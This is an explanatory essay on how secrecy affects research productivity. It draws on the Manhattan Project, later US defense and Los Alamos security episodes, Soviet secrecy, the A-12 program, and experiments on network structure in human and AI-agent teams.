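Archer (2021), in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project*, found that the laboratory's computing output did rise sharply, but Lewis's count for 1944 is much higher than Feynman's.

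| Source | Before | After | Increase in monthly output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feynman | 3 problems in 9 months | 9 problems in 3 months | Ninefold |
| Archer | Fewer than 1 a month | 12 in 4 months, April to July 1945 | More than threefold |
| Lewis | 8 by the end of 1944, after about 9 months | 17 in all of 1945 | About 1.6 times |

Lewis's figure for 1945 includes the months after the war, when the group had less reason to hurry. By his count for 1944 and Archer's for the spring and summer of 1945, output rose from about 0.9 problems a month to 3, a little more than threefold.

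Much else had changed by then. In November 1944 the group started to use faster IBM machines, some of which could multiply three numbers at once or divide. In January 1945 the laboratory moved Stanley Frankel, who ran the group, to other work. Feynman himself says that Frankel became so absorbed in playing with the machines that he stopped supervising anyone. The staff had also had a year of practice, and the first bomb test was approaching.

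The soldiers also learned to run up to three problems at once, using different colored cards for each, so that fewer machines stood idle. Archer considers this a major part of the speedup. If the group had previously run one problem at a time and could now always run three, this change alone would have raised output from 0.9 problems a month to about 2.7, which is nearly the whole increase. It would not have made any single problem faster, and when a colleague asked for one urgent result within weeks, Feynman recalls saying that was impossible.

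The soldiers may have thought of some of these improvements because Feynman had told them what they were doing. They realized, for example, that a wrong number in the cards affected only nearby values at first, so they could recalculate a small batch around the error while the main stack kept moving. They could hardly have seen this without understanding the calculation, but anyone in the room could have noticed idle machines. Feynman's lecture covered both the purpose of the work and the meaning of the numbers, so it is unclear whether motivation or understanding made the difference. An organization that wants to keep its purpose secret could still explain the calculation.

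The exact date of the lecture matters, but it is uncertain. Archer puts it probably in April 1945, after a month in which the group had finished nothing. The new machines had arrived and Frankel had left months before that, so neither change easily explains a sudden rise in April. However, a group that runs several long problems together can also finish them together, so some of April's results may have come from work done in March. Lewis tells the story as part of the slow start in 1944, which would put the lecture before the new machines came.

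Feynman gave this account in 1975, three decades after the events. People remember round numbers and clear turning points better than gradual improvement, and his version also reflects well on his own leadership. The laboratory's other computing group, mostly women with desk calculators, was never told the purpose of its work and could have provided a comparison, but there are no equivalent figures for its output. Telling the soldiers probably helped, but Feynman's account is not enough to conclude that it made them nine times as fast.

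### How Oak Ridge stored its uranium

Feynman's second story is about safety. Staff at Oak Ridge kept mismeasuring how much uranium-235 their samples contained, and written instructions from Los Alamos did not help. The physicist Emilio Segrè asked to go and see what they were doing. The Army at first refused, because it wanted to keep all of Los Alamos's information in one place. When he finally went, he saw workers wheeling around a large container of uranium solution, and they told him they planned to handle purified uranium the same way.

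Army officers had worked out roughly how much purified uranium a bomb required, which Feynman remembered as about 20 kilograms, and knew that the plant would never have that much in one place. They did not know that water slows the neutrons that sustain a chain reaction, or that slow neutrons are far more effective at sustaining it. In water, less than a tenth as much uranium could start a reaction and kill people nearby with radiation.

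Two groups at Los Alamos calculated safe amounts of uranium, and Feynman went to inspect the plant. He found boxes of uranium on both sides of the same wall, a danger that Segrè had missed. A colonel wanted him to give the staff safety rules without explaining how neutrons behave. Feynman replied that the staff could not follow rules they did not understand, and that Los Alamos would not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless they were given the explanation. The colonel agreed. The engineers then set up groups to do their own calculations and redesigned the plant.

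Under Groves's need-to-know rule, the staff should have been told about slow neutrons, because they needed that knowledge to do their jobs. The rule failed because the officers who decided what the staff needed to know were also unaware of the hazard. Someone who understands the physics can notice a danger that no rule covers, such as boxes on the other side of a wall.

The National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists Richard P Feynman* confirms that Feynman went to Oak Ridge to help with safety. His claim that the plant would otherwise have blown up is harder to check. By his own account, the plant had only tiny amounts of uranium-235 at the time, so someone might have discovered the danger before it became serious. If nobody had, an accident could have set the project back far more than all the everyday delays from secrecy, and managers could not have predicted it from those delays.

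Feynman also describes a trip to the project's Chicago laboratory, where he asked each group to explain its problem. He suggested a different approach to one researcher, who then solved in half an hour a problem the group had worked on for three months. Feynman probably remembered this visit better than those where he had nothing to suggest, but such gains depend on outsiders being able to visit.

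### Tightening and loosening the rules

Borpujari studied how the project's secrecy changed over time, using more than 3,800 pages of archival material, over 2,200 of them first-hand accounts such as letters, memos, memoirs and testimony. He divides that history into three overlapping phases.

At first, from 1939 to 1940, scientists mostly published as usual and produced around a hundred papers on nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms, in 1939 alone. When some began to withhold results, they could not agree on what to hide. The Princeton physicist Louis Turner asked Szilard whether a speculative article could do any harm, and admitted that he could not work out the guiding principle. Szilard advised him to wait. Abelson and a colleague at Berkeley, who knew nothing of this exchange, published similar ideas that summer.

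In the second phase, from 1940 to 1942, the government became involved and a formal ban on publication replaced the voluntary one. By then the Patent Office was also issuing its secrecy orders. The third phase began when the Army took over in 1942. This period had badges, fences and separate sites, along with a growing number of partial disclosures. Recruiters could not tell scientists what Los Alamos was for, but they could say that the work was secret and might help end the war. Groves told the board of the chemical company Du Pont much the same, while eight key Du Pont employees visited the Chicago laboratory and received all the available data.

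*Adaptive Secrecy in the Making of the Atomic Bomb* (Borpujari, 2025), the published version of the study, calls this pattern adaptive secrecy. What people shared and concealed changed as the tension between creating knowledge and protecting it changed. *How covert innovation can work in practice* (Gustafsson) summarizes the difficulty at each stage. Early on, people are unsure which findings are worth protecting. As the project grows, it has to decide who may know the core secret, and it can tell everyone else that a secret exists and why it matters. Later, the project has to check whether people without full access can still do their jobs. They may need some technical background, like the lecture on neutrons that Feynman gave at Oak Ridge.

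Borpujari's study usefully describes how a large project can be partly open and partly closed. It can't show that this mixture made the Manhattan Project succeed, because he examined only that project, chose it partly because its secrecy was so visible, and set out to explain how it had managed secrecy successfully. He also takes some examples from Feynman's recollections, so the study doesn't independently confirm those recollections.

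Some of the loosening came from individual scientists rather than from policy. Abelson used a go-between because the official channels had failed him, and Segrè had to push for his visit. A manager who copies the project's written rules will not necessarily get staff willing to challenge them.

### The spies at the open site

The openness at Los Alamos also helped the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British team, and Theodore Hall, a Harvard graduate still in his teens, each gave Soviet intelligence details of the plutonium bomb without knowing about the other. Soviet scientists could check the two reports against each other, which made them more useful. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American design.

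Closing the colloquia would not have stopped Fuchs, whose work on the theory of implosion required him to know a great deal about it, but it might have kept him from learning about other parts of the bomb. The restrictions did not keep spies out of less trusted positions either. David Greenglass, an Army machinist at Los Alamos, passed on rough sketches of bomb parts. George Koval spied for the Soviet Union at Oak Ridge, where his job in radiation safety took him around much of the plant. Safety staff have to cross compartments to do their work, which makes them valuable to a spy agency, just as crossing compartments made Segrè's visit valuable to Oak Ridge.

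Procedures for handling documents were sometimes weak too. Soon after the war, Feynman needed a document on a Saturday, when the laboratory's guarded vault was shut. The man in charge of declassification kept copies of every document in nine filing cabinets in his office because he had grown tired of walking to the vault. Feynman guessed the combination, which came from a well-known mathematical constant, and it opened all nine.

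The historian David Holloway estimated that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one, so spying probably saved it two or three years. The open discussions at Los Alamos can account for only part of that, since Fuchs had started spying before he arrived there. Groves's immediate concern was Germany, and there is no sign that it obtained the design. This is weak evidence that his rules worked, because Germany's bomb program had made little progress and would have struggled to use stolen information.

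### What the project's success can show

The project tested a bomb less than three years after Groves took over, so a project can clearly succeed with compartmentalization on this scale. Compartmentalization could still have slowed the work, but it is hard to tell how much. There was no second Manhattan Project with different rules to compare it with, and comparing Los Alamos with Oak Ridge would be misleading because Los Alamos was mainly solving research problems while Oak Ridge was mainly running a factory.

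The exceptions officials made are more informative than the project's final success. Groves believed in compartmentalization and had the authority to impose it, yet he accepted a laboratory where scientists could talk to each other. Security officers let Feynman brief the soldiers, and a colonel let him explain neutrons at Oak Ridge. In each case, someone responsible for secrecy decided that a restriction was doing too much harm. Scientists may have forced some of these concessions because they were hard to replace. But officials made them for people who had to solve unfamiliar problems, and seldom for people repeating a known task.

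The project also had advantages that would have hidden some of the losses. It could afford to develop several ways of enriching uranium at once, so a poor choice or a missed connection did less damage than it would have in a smaller organization. Recruiters persuaded scientists to move without telling them where they were going or what they would work on, largely because the country was at war. A peacetime employer could not count on that willingness.

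## What has secrecy cost state research since 1945?

After the war, the American government still kept much of its military research secret, although the emergency that had made scientists willing to put up with secrecy was over. Governments, like firms, can count the money they spend on security more easily than the research they lose to it.

A task force of the Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the Defense Department on science, left out the money spent on security and asked only how far secrecy was likely to hold back American technology. The physicist Frederick Seitz chaired the task force, and its members included Edward Teller, a champion of the hydrogen bomb, so it was not a group opposed to weapons research.

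### How long does a secret last?

The task force guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for about five years on average, but advised the government not to rely on more than one year for vital information. The most important secrets may last the shortest time because rivals try hardest to get them. Secrets got out through spies and leaks, and rivals also made the same discoveries independently. Britain and China, for example, each built a hydrogen bomb quickly despite elaborate American and Soviet secrecy.

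A secret that won't last long justifies fewer restrictions on staff because a leak does less damage. In the earlier illustrative calculation, a leak cost $500 million and the best number of people to tell was 39. Suppose that $500 million comes from a secret worth $100 million a year that would otherwise last five more years. If rivals would discover it within a year anyway, a leak costs only $100 million, and the best number rises to 199.

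Restrictions also tend to last longer than the secrets they protect. A project that a rule slows by 5% for five years loses three months of work. If the secret lasts only one year, about 2.4 of those months are lost after there is nothing left to protect. At the time, much of the technical information that the government classified as top secret became public only after 12 years. The task force wanted every classified document to carry an expiry date, usually one to five years away.

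This argument is weaker if secrets are short-lived because staff leak them, since stricter rules might then make secrets last longer. The task force did not estimate how often rivals stole secrets rather than working them out themselves. A year's secrecy can also matter a great deal in a close race, and the task force accepted that secrecy was most useful for keeping a lead while a weapon was in development.

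### Why the task force wanted 90% less secrecy

The task force thought the government would benefit from cutting classified scientific and technical information by perhaps 90%. It wanted to keep detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques secret but leave research and most early development open. Secrecy at those stages could stifle criticism and frustrate researchers, while protecting findings that a competent rival could reproduce. Officials could also protect the remaining secrets better if there were far fewer of them.

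As evidence, it cited fields that had done well without secrecy. It credited the release of wartime research in 1946 with greatly extending the American lead in microwave electronics and computing. Work on civilian nuclear reactors sped up after the government declassified the field in the mid-1950s. These fields might have grown quickly anyway, because they also had new customers and plenty of money. Gross's study of wartime patents is better evidence that secrecy delays later inventions.

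Laboratories doing highly classified work were also finding it harder to recruit the most brilliant scientists. One member of the task force predicted that American weapons research would be little better than mediocre if the trend lasted another decade. The task force blamed the recruiting difficulty partly on isolation from other scientists, but it gave no recruitment figures. The Vietnam War had also made military work unpopular at universities, and declassifying documents would not have changed that.

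The task force was especially critical of "special access," which limits a program to an approved list of people on top of the usual security clearance. It judged that this was more likely than not to seriously impede difficult technical programs. During the war, most of the best scientists had worked on secret projects full time, so even a closed project could draw on varied talent. By 1970 many of the most competent people were only loosely connected to military research, and a short list could easily leave out someone with the answer.

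### The aircraft whose costs few people could check

Special access can also keep bad news from managers. In January 1988 the Navy hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas to develop the A-12, a stealth attack aircraft, as a special access program. Navy and Pentagon inquiries found that this status had hindered or blocked oversight by senior officers and civilians (Aviation Week, 1990). For example, the A-12 office did not send Navy headquarters the regular performance report that program offices normally sent, because the software that produced it ran on an outside computer not cleared for secret material.

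Abba (2026) recalls in *The A-12 Cost Overrun* that the Pentagon's own cost analysts could not see the A-12 figures until March 26, 1990, more than two years after the Navy signed the contract. One analyst received clearance that day and promptly reported that the contract was a disaster.

But access did not solve the problem. According to Aviation Week, the Defense Department ignored its own warning signs that spring. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* lists excessive secrecy as one cause among several. The contractors were too optimistic and did not alert the Navy in time, and some officials who knew of the trouble were reluctant to challenge their superiors. Secrecy reduced the number of people who could warn of the trouble, but it doesn't explain why those who were warned did so little.

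Defense Secretary Dick Cheney canceled the A-12 aircraft in January 1991, after the government had spent almost $2.7 billion on the development contract, according to GAO (1991), the audit office of Congress. Secrecy may not account for most of that, because the aircraft might have failed even if every Pentagon analyst had seen the accounts. But spending averaged about $75 million a month, so if secrecy delayed the cancellation by even six months, it wasted about $450 million.

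### Los Alamos after the Wen Ho Lee affair

In 1999 Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos, was suspected of giving nuclear secrets to China. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and in 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling classified information. In May 2000, while his case was still open, members of a nuclear emergency team at the laboratory noticed two hard drives of weapons data were missing. Senior managers didn't hear about it for more than three weeks, although the rules required a report within eight hours. The drives were found behind a photocopier in June.

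The Department of Energy, which owns the laboratory, responded to the two cases by appointing a "security czar," requiring key staff to take polygraph tests, and tightening control of the vaults. It also had a policy of "zero tolerance" for breaches of information security.

Two former members of Congress, Baker and Hamilton (2000), reviewed the loss of the drives. They concluded in *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* that recent events had devastated morale and productivity at Los Alamos and had already made it harder to attract and keep talented people. The rules changed often, and managers seldom consulted the staff who had to follow them. Some employees could not run programs they needed if the programs took longer than the time between bathroom breaks, presumably because nobody could leave the computer unattended.

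Much of the damage came from the investigations rather than from restrictions on sharing information. Staff worked among FBI agents and crime-scene tape, and some took out second mortgages to pay lawyers. A serious fire had also just hit Los Alamos. Baker and Hamilton attributed the fall in morale to all these events, relying on interviews rather than measurements of output. One employee told them that the laboratory had lost half its computing scientists in three years because of the emphasis on punishment. They did not verify this figure, and technology companies were also hiring heavily at the time.

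Fear of punishment probably made the secrets less safe as well. An employee said that a year earlier he would have been inclined to work with the security staff, but he was now too scared to talk to anyone. Baker and Hamilton warned that people who could go to prison for a mistake would hide it, and the laboratory would not learn where its security was weak.

### The Hamre commission

The Energy Secretary then asked John Hamre, a former deputy defense secretary, to lead a wider inquiry into all the department's laboratories. Hamre wrote in *Science and Security at Risk*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that many of the new security measures were misguided or misapplied and had contributed to a decline in morale, most notably at the three nuclear weapons laboratories. The measures also applied to laboratories that did unclassified work. He warned that the government could lose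 top scientists, even from the unclassified laboratories, if it did not give them a say in security decisions.

Hamre's 19-member Commission on Science and Security reported in 2002 that the department's policies risked undermining both its science and its security. It also found that decisions about security spending didn't account for the research that the laboratories gave up because of the measures. The department therefore had no system for estimating how much work a new measure would delay.

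The commission met no scientists who thought protecting secrets was unimportant, and no security staff who thought scientists could do without outside contacts. They disagreed about what needed protection and how much. Hamre described the department's real secrets as a small part of its mostly unclassified work, and argued that the department was protecting them badly because it was trying to protect everything.

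Scientists at Los Alamos strongly opposed the polygraph tests on philosophical and scientific grounds. Baker and Hamilton did not try to judge whether the security gained from the tests outweighed the country's loss of scientists who left because of them. The commission advised using polygraphs mainly to investigate specific suspicions, and only sparingly to screen staff. According to the American Institute of Physics, the department said it had begun to carry out 39 of the commission's 45 recommendations.

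Neither inquiry showed how much research the laboratories lost. Witkowsky says in *A Report of The Commission on Science and Security* that poorly designed procedures were undermining creativity and innovation, but the commission had no count of projects that failed or scientists who turned down jobs. The scientists who complained also stood to benefit from looser rules. Still, Baker and Hamilton were just as critical of the laboratory's carelessness, so they are less likely to have simply adopted the scientists' view.

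### The shutdown over two disks that never existed

In July 2004, the director of Los Alamos suspended all but critical work after the laboratory reported two classified computer disks missing and a laser accident partially blinded a student. According to GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), the laboratory divided its work into 384 activities and grouped them by risk. Low-risk activities made up 89% of the total, and nearly all of them resumed by mid-August. Most of the riskiest, including work with classified disks, resumed between October and February, and a few that had continued under special supervision did not return to normal until May 2005.

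An investigation later concluded that the disks had never existed. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly*, two employees had signed, without checking, an inventory sheet that listed the disks. The laboratory's director said that the mystery might otherwise have ended quickly. Handling procedures usually take researchers a few minutes at a time, but here a false inventory entry helped stop work for months.

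The laboratory estimated that the shutdown cost $121 million. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that oversees the laboratory, calculated an upper limit of $370 million.

| Cost in millions | Laboratory's estimate | NNSA's upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Labor in research programs | $74 | $196 |
| Support and administration | $23 | $154 |
| Materials and other costs | $24 | $20 |
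| Total | $121 | $370 |

GAO considered neither figure accurate, because the laboratory had not recorded how much time people spent on the shutdown. GAO illustrates the difference with a hypothetical unit that has daily labor costs of $10,000 and spends 40% of its time on low-risk work. Once that work resumed, the laboratory would count $6,000 a day as the cost of the shutdown, while NNSA would count the full $10,000 until all the unit's work had resumed. The laboratory also left out most of the cost of managers and support staff who had gone back to work. Including that cost would have raised its estimate to about $155 million.

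These sums are mostly the pay of people whose normal work had stopped, so they are a poor measure of how much research the country lost. Some scientists used the time to write papers and catch up on less urgent projects. But neither estimate includes the cost of later delays, or of fixing the 3,047 safety and security problems that the laboratory put off until after work resumed.

Many programs missed interim deadlines, but the nuclear weapons program changed only one major delivery date. It kept the other dates partly by leaving scientists less time to analyze tests and correct designs. Laboratory and NNSA managers told GAO that almost all programs had caught up by the end of September 2005. The managers had some reason to play down the harm, but if they were right, most of the delayed work was eventually done.

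Secrecy caused only part of the cost, since the director was also worried about accidents. The reviews found more than 400 problems that staff had to fix before they could restart, and some of those fixes may have prevented injuries. The laboratory also cut its stock of classified disks and drives from about 35,000 to 20,000 and moved them into 20 central libraries. The task force had argued in 1970 that officials could protect secrets better if there were fewer of them.

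The shutdown did not end the breaches. GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008) reports that a contract employee unlawfully removed classified information in 2006. Lab Manager's *Strained Relations Between NNSA and National Security Laboratories Threatens Quality of Science* reports that by 2012 a National Research Council committee found that safety and security at the weapons laboratories no longer needed special attention. But staff and managers still felt that NNSA was micromanaging them, and the committee called for the two sides to rebuild trust.

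### How much secrecy cost the Soviet state

The Soviet Union took secrecy much further. In *Secret Leviathan*, the economic historian Mark Harrison argues that secrecy at first helped the Communist Party hold power and build a strong state. But beyond a certain point, more secrecy made the regime safer while leaving the state less able to get things done.

Harrison's best measured example comes from the archives of the Soviet security police (KGB) in Lithuania. *Accounting for Secrets* (2013) sorts the agency's management files by subject, leaving out case files on individuals. Of the 1,003 management files the agency opened between 1954 and 1982, 34% were about keeping track of secret documents, more than any other subject. Officials recorded every secret document from its creation until they burned or archived it. Those records were also secret, so officials had to track them too. In 1973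 the agency handled 1.3 million secret items, or about 1,000 per employee.

Harrison estimated that the three American departments with the most secrets spent $5.7 billion on protecting classified information in 2010. That was about 3% of their labor costs, roughly a tenth of the Lithuanian share. The comparison is rough because the Lithuanian figure is based on the paper files of a small secret police force, while the American one is based on spending by whole departments decades later. Nobody knows whether the files reflect how KGB officers spent their time. The true Lithuanian share could have been higher than 34%, since officials seem to have burned most of the registers of incoming and outgoing mail.

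This figure covers only the work of administering secrecy and excludes its effects on other work. *Secrecy and State Capacity* (Harrison, 2017) describes what happened when Stalin sharply raised the penalties for careless disclosure in 1947. Each labor camp's existence was a state secret, so its commandant could not legally give its name to a supplier or its location to the railway. Frightened officials protected themselves by passing the problem to their superiors and setting up committees, none of which solved it. Business slowed for a while, then recovered as people found ways around the law.

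Secrecy harmed weapons research in a different way. In the 1930s, designers used secrecy to keep away competitors and potential buyers, and defense factories withheld their production costs from the military, which was legally entitled to a price based on them. Managers were using a rule meant to stop foreign spies to avoid scrutiny from their own side. Harrison cites press reports suggesting that this was still happening half a century later.

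Secrecy also affected who got promoted, because most responsible jobs required KGB clearance. In one Lithuanian city, the KGB held 128 pieces of compromising evidence against 79 people in senior posts. Only three concerned suspicious behavior at the time. The rest were mostly about people's relatives, their childhood or what they had done decades earlier. Harrison suspects that vetting held back talented people, but he has no measure of how many. The state still employed many people it distrusted because it could not easily replace them.

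By the 1980s even the Soviet Union's leaders apparently did not know how much the country spent on defense. Officials had originally hidden the figure to mislead foreign negotiators, and they hid it so well that Mikhail Gorbachev could not find it out when he wanted to decide whether to spend less.

Harrison reasons that if Soviet rulers accepted such large costs, they must have expected benefits at least as large. But they couldn't determine the size of their own defense budget, so they probably didn't know what secrecy was costing them either. They also wanted secrecy mainly to stay in power, a benefit that doesn't apply to a research laboratory.

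### The thefts that never happened

Security officials can reply that all these inquiries cover only the harm secrecy does, because nobody writes a report when a spy gives up on a well-guarded vault. Baker and Hamilton, who were worried about morale, also warned that a single major loss could do irreversible damage. The missing hard drives held information that could have helped a hostile group design a nuclear weapon. *The history of secrecy in the context of wars*, a Russian journal article, similarly defends Soviet secrecy as the normal way for any state to protect itself during a war or when one is approaching.

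A laboratory's clean record says little about whether a secrecy rule works. Suppose a rule cuts the yearly chance of a disastrous theft from 1% to 0.6%. Over 50 years, a laboratory has about a 60% chance of suffering no such theft without the rule and a 74% chance with it. That difference is too small to detect from one laboratory's history, but the rule could still be well worth having if a theft would cost billions.

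But the same uncertainty applies to the research that secrecy prevents, so uncertainty alone can't justify stricter rules. Security officials, like the lawyers who advise firms, have reason to err on the side of caution. They can at least say which thief a rule is meant to stop and how, and hire people to test whether it would. They can also ask how soon rivals would learn the secret without stealing it. If that would take a year, even a perfect rule can prevent only a year's losses.

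## Can secrecy make a research team more productive?

Security officials usually defend secrecy as protection against theft. Some researchers argue that it can also improve the research itself, even if nobody is trying to steal it. The CIA and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, often discourage staff from sharing information with each other, yet such agencies have produced radical inventions like the spy satellite.

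### Testing an idea before the boss can refuse it

Joseph and Poznansky (2024), in *Secret Innovation*, try to explain this with a model of a researcher and a manager in a government agency. The researcher has a risky idea that needs a pilot study before the manager can decide whether to put it into use. Each step can bring political trouble, such as blame for wasting money or causing an accident. Whoever authorizes a step takes most of the blame, and the other takes a small share. In an open agency the manager has to authorize both steps, but in a secretive one the researcher can run the pilot without asking.

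Suppose, for example, that the pilot has a 30% chance of success and a successful project is worth 10 points to each of them. Whoever authorizes the pilot loses 2 points, and whoever authorizes the final product loses 6. The other person loses a tenth as much at each step.

| Who authorizes the pilot | Manager's expected gain | Researcher's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| The manager, openly | −0.8 | 2.6 |
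| The researcher, secretly | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The manager would refuse an open request, because the blame for both steps outweighs the likely benefit. If the researcher runs the pilot in secret, both of them gain. They want the same outcome and face the same downsides, so the researcher isn't hiding the pilot to pursue a private aim. The manager also has a reason not to check, because on discovering the pilot they would have to stop it or accept the blame for it.

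Joseph and Poznansky expect agencies to abandon a larger share of secret projects than of open ones after the pilot, because the ideas behind the secret projects look less promising to begin with. But they also expect the surviving secret projects to include more radical inventions.

One of their cases is CORONA, the first American reconnaissance satellite. It grew out of an Air Force project whose details went to senior managers and Congress. Nobody had yet put a satellite into orbit, and the Air Force secretary, Donald Quarles, barred the team from building even a mockup without his approval. He then refused to start a serious development program. The team's leaders planned to announce that they were canceling the project and restart it covertly under the CIA.

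The case supports the idea that open agencies reject risky projects, but it is weaker evidence that secrecy saved this one. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, before President Eisenhower approved CORONA, and the launch changed American officials' minds about satellites. The Air Force might then have approved the project too. Eisenhower also knew about the plan, so the case doesn't show what happens when a researcher quietly tests an idea without the top manager's knowledge.

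MKULTRA, the CIA's search for a method of mind control, fits the model better. In 1953 the agency's director, Allen Dulles, put the chemist Sidney Gottlieb in charge and exempted the project's $300,000 from financial controls. Gottlieb's team gave LSD to people without their knowledge. One of them, an Army employee named Frank Olson, died in a fall from a hotel window within weeks. Dulles criticized Gottlieb's judgment but did not order a wider audit. After nearly a decade, Gottlieb concluded that the drugs and techniques were too unpredictable to be useful.

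Secrecy did keep this project alive, but the project caused serious harm and produced no usable method. The model includes the costs to the researcher and the manager but not to the people they experiment on, so a project can benefit both of them and still be a disaster. The model also applies only if researchers report failures honestly. Gottlieb eventually did, but the contractors on the Navy's A-12 aircraft were slow to pass on bad news, and secrecy made it easier for them to delay.

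Employees of private companies hide projects from their managers too, a practice known as bootlegging. Imperial College London describes research at a science-led company where these projects often succeeded, perhaps because only very motivated people took the risk. Otto (2018), in *The generative properties of secrecy in idea development*, cites a study by Criscuolo and colleagues that linked bootlegging to high innovative performance. They argue that hiding an early idea protects it from managers who would dismiss it too soon. But good researchers may be more likely both to bootleg and to succeed. A company can also give people this freedom openly, as 3M does by letting staff spend part of their time on projects they choose.

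### How a shared secret can bring a team together

In *Double or Quits*, Courpasson and Younès (2018) studied company scientists who worked on a project in secret. The risks made the group more committed, cohesive and efficient. The scientists also interacted more with each other, and Courpasson and Younès attribute the group's creativity to this rather than to any one person's talent. In Otto's account of the study, the scientists worked together more intensively because they felt both responsible and vulnerable.

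Secrecy could plausibly help in this way, but a case study of one group can't show how well the same scientists would have worked in the open. A tight deadline might have brought them together just as well. Managers would also struggle to create the effect on purpose, because part of it came from the danger of working in secret, and staff on an officially secret project don't face that danger from their own employer.

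In Otto's own case study, of a small drug company, confidentiality helped people share more, much as binding contracts did at HP Labs. The idea for the company's main drug came from a small, confidential meeting at which the founders, then at another company, showed an outside scientist their latest blood-test results. Such meetings gave people more freedom to think aloud. Otto had done only seven interviews for the case, and the drug was still in clinical trials, so it is too early to call the idea a success.

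### Do people think better when they can't copy each other?

In Boudreau and Lakhani's programming contest, the closed group tried more approaches, but the open group produced the best program. A later experiment had the opposite result. In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) gave 180 data scientists problems such as predicting a company's weekly sales. Each of the eight trials compared two groups working on the same problem. Members of one group saw the four best solutions from the whole group, while members of the other saw only the solutions of four neighbors.

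After one round, the average solution in the fully connected groups was 69% better, because most members had copied the best one available. But this left them clustered around a mediocre answer. Over 15 rounds, the sparsely connected groups found 36% more solutions, and their best was 20% better on average. They found the best possible answer in four of the eight trials, while the fully connected groups never did.

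The two experiments allowed different kinds of sharing. Boudreau and Lakhani's contestants could read a rival's code, work out why it was good and combine it with their own. Brackbill and Centola's participants could only copy a whole solution or make small changes to the one they had. Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, simulated both kinds of contact. A sparse network worked best when people mostly copied, but connecting everyone worked best when they mostly asked each other for suggestions on their own problem. Laboratory colleagues can do more than copy, so their situation is probably closer to the second simulation.

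Sparse networks also differ from sealed compartments because ideas can still travel through them. In Brackbill and Centola's sparse groups, good solutions spread from neighbor to neighbor, and by the end most members had a better answer than anyone in the other group. *Collective minds* describes an experiment by Derex and Boyd in which six people had to discover a series of virtual compounds. They got further when they worked in three pairs and exchanged members twice than when all six worked together. A strict need-to-know rule would have forbidden those exchanges.

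Smaldino, Moser and colleagues (2023) conclude from many models that groups find better answers if they keep exploring different ideas for longer (*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*). But the group eventually has to settle on the best idea, and exploring for longer delays that. Experiments with people have had mixed results. In one large study, fully connected groups did best on complex problems because people kept trying different things even though they could see each other's work.

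Secrecy may also hide the wrong things. Shore, Bernstein and Lazer found in *Facts and Figuring* (2014) that the same network can increase or reduce the variety of a group's knowledge, depending on whether people are sharing facts or interpretations. Need-to-know rules typically withhold facts. A manager who wants independent opinions could instead give everyone the same data and ask them to write down their conclusions before they talk. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that groups of AI agents started with more varied ideas when they wrote separately first than when they used ordinary discussion.

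AI agents also make it easy to compare isolated and communicating teams many times. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) had agents running on the same model play unfamiliar puzzle games. Teams of five that shared their findings solved 8.0% of the games on average, compared with 2.2% for the best of five isolated agents. The isolated group needed 33 agents to match a team of five. The agents were told to try distinct approaches and to adopt another agent's only if it was clearly better, so their approaches varied even though they shared their findings.

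Isolated agents could still do better when computing power was limited or when there was no clear measure of progress. *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search* (2026) finds that communicating agents with more reasoning ability herded onto the most informative paths, which reduced the benefit of communicating. Real research often lacks a clear measure of progress, so keeping people's first attempts separate may make more sense in a laboratory than in a puzzle game.

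### When silos help the people at the top

*Aggregative Efficiency of Bayesian Learning in Networks* (Dasaratha and He, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for silos. In its model, workers join an organization in successive cohorts and try to answer the same yes-or-no question. Each worker has some private evidence and sees the previous cohort's conclusions, but not the evidence behind them.

If researchers all see each other's conclusions, they all draw on the same earlier opinions when forming their own. A newcomer who finds ten colleagues in agreement can't tell how much of that agreement reflects new evidence. In the long run, each cohort, however large, adds less than two people's worth of evidence to what its members know.

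Silos keep the groups' opinions independent, so an executive who sees all of them learns much more. For cohorts of 12 workers, the model gives these long-run figures:

| How the 12 workers are organized | Evidence each worker gains per cohort | Evidence the executive gains per cohort |
|---|---|---|
| One group | 1.9 people's worth | 1.9 people's worth |
| Six pairs | 1.5 | 9 |
| Twelve people working alone | 1 | 12 |

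**The silos help only if a few decision-makers can see into all of them and the organization depends mainly on their decisions.** The workers learn less. If the executive could see only three of the six pairs, the gain would fall from 9 to 4.5. Even seeing every team's results doesn't guarantee that a manager will notice how they fit together. General Groves came close to having that full view in the Manhattan Project, but he still regretted how long it took to see that the uranium enrichment methods could be combined.

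The model also leaves out much of what researchers do, because its workers weigh evidence on one question and never build on each other's inventions. The organization could also do better without silos. Dasaratha and He show that almost no information is lost if each newcomer also sees the private evidence of just one person from the previous cohort, such as a mentor. Everyone would then gain about as much per cohort as the executive does when all 12 people work alone. Information is lost when people share conclusions without the evidence behind them, and secrecy rules can easily make that worse.

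### What made Skunk Works and Apple successful?

Lockheed's Skunk Works, which the engineer Kelly Johnson set up in 1943, is probably the most famous secret research team in industry. It built the XP-80, an early jet fighter, in 143 days, and later the U-2 spy plane. Johnson wrote 14 rules for running it, one of which requires strict control over outsiders' access. Others give the manager almost complete control, keep the team very small, limit reports and require daily cooperation with the military customer. Johnson also put designers close to the workshop, where they could quickly see whether a part fit.

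Secrecy may have made some of this easier, since officials can't interfere in a project they don't know about. But a company can give a small team money and authority without hiding it. Secrecy also wasn't enough by itself. Skunk Works' F-117 stealth aircraft first flew in 1981, less than three years after the Air Force approved its full development, but the Navy's A-12, which was also a special access program, never flew.

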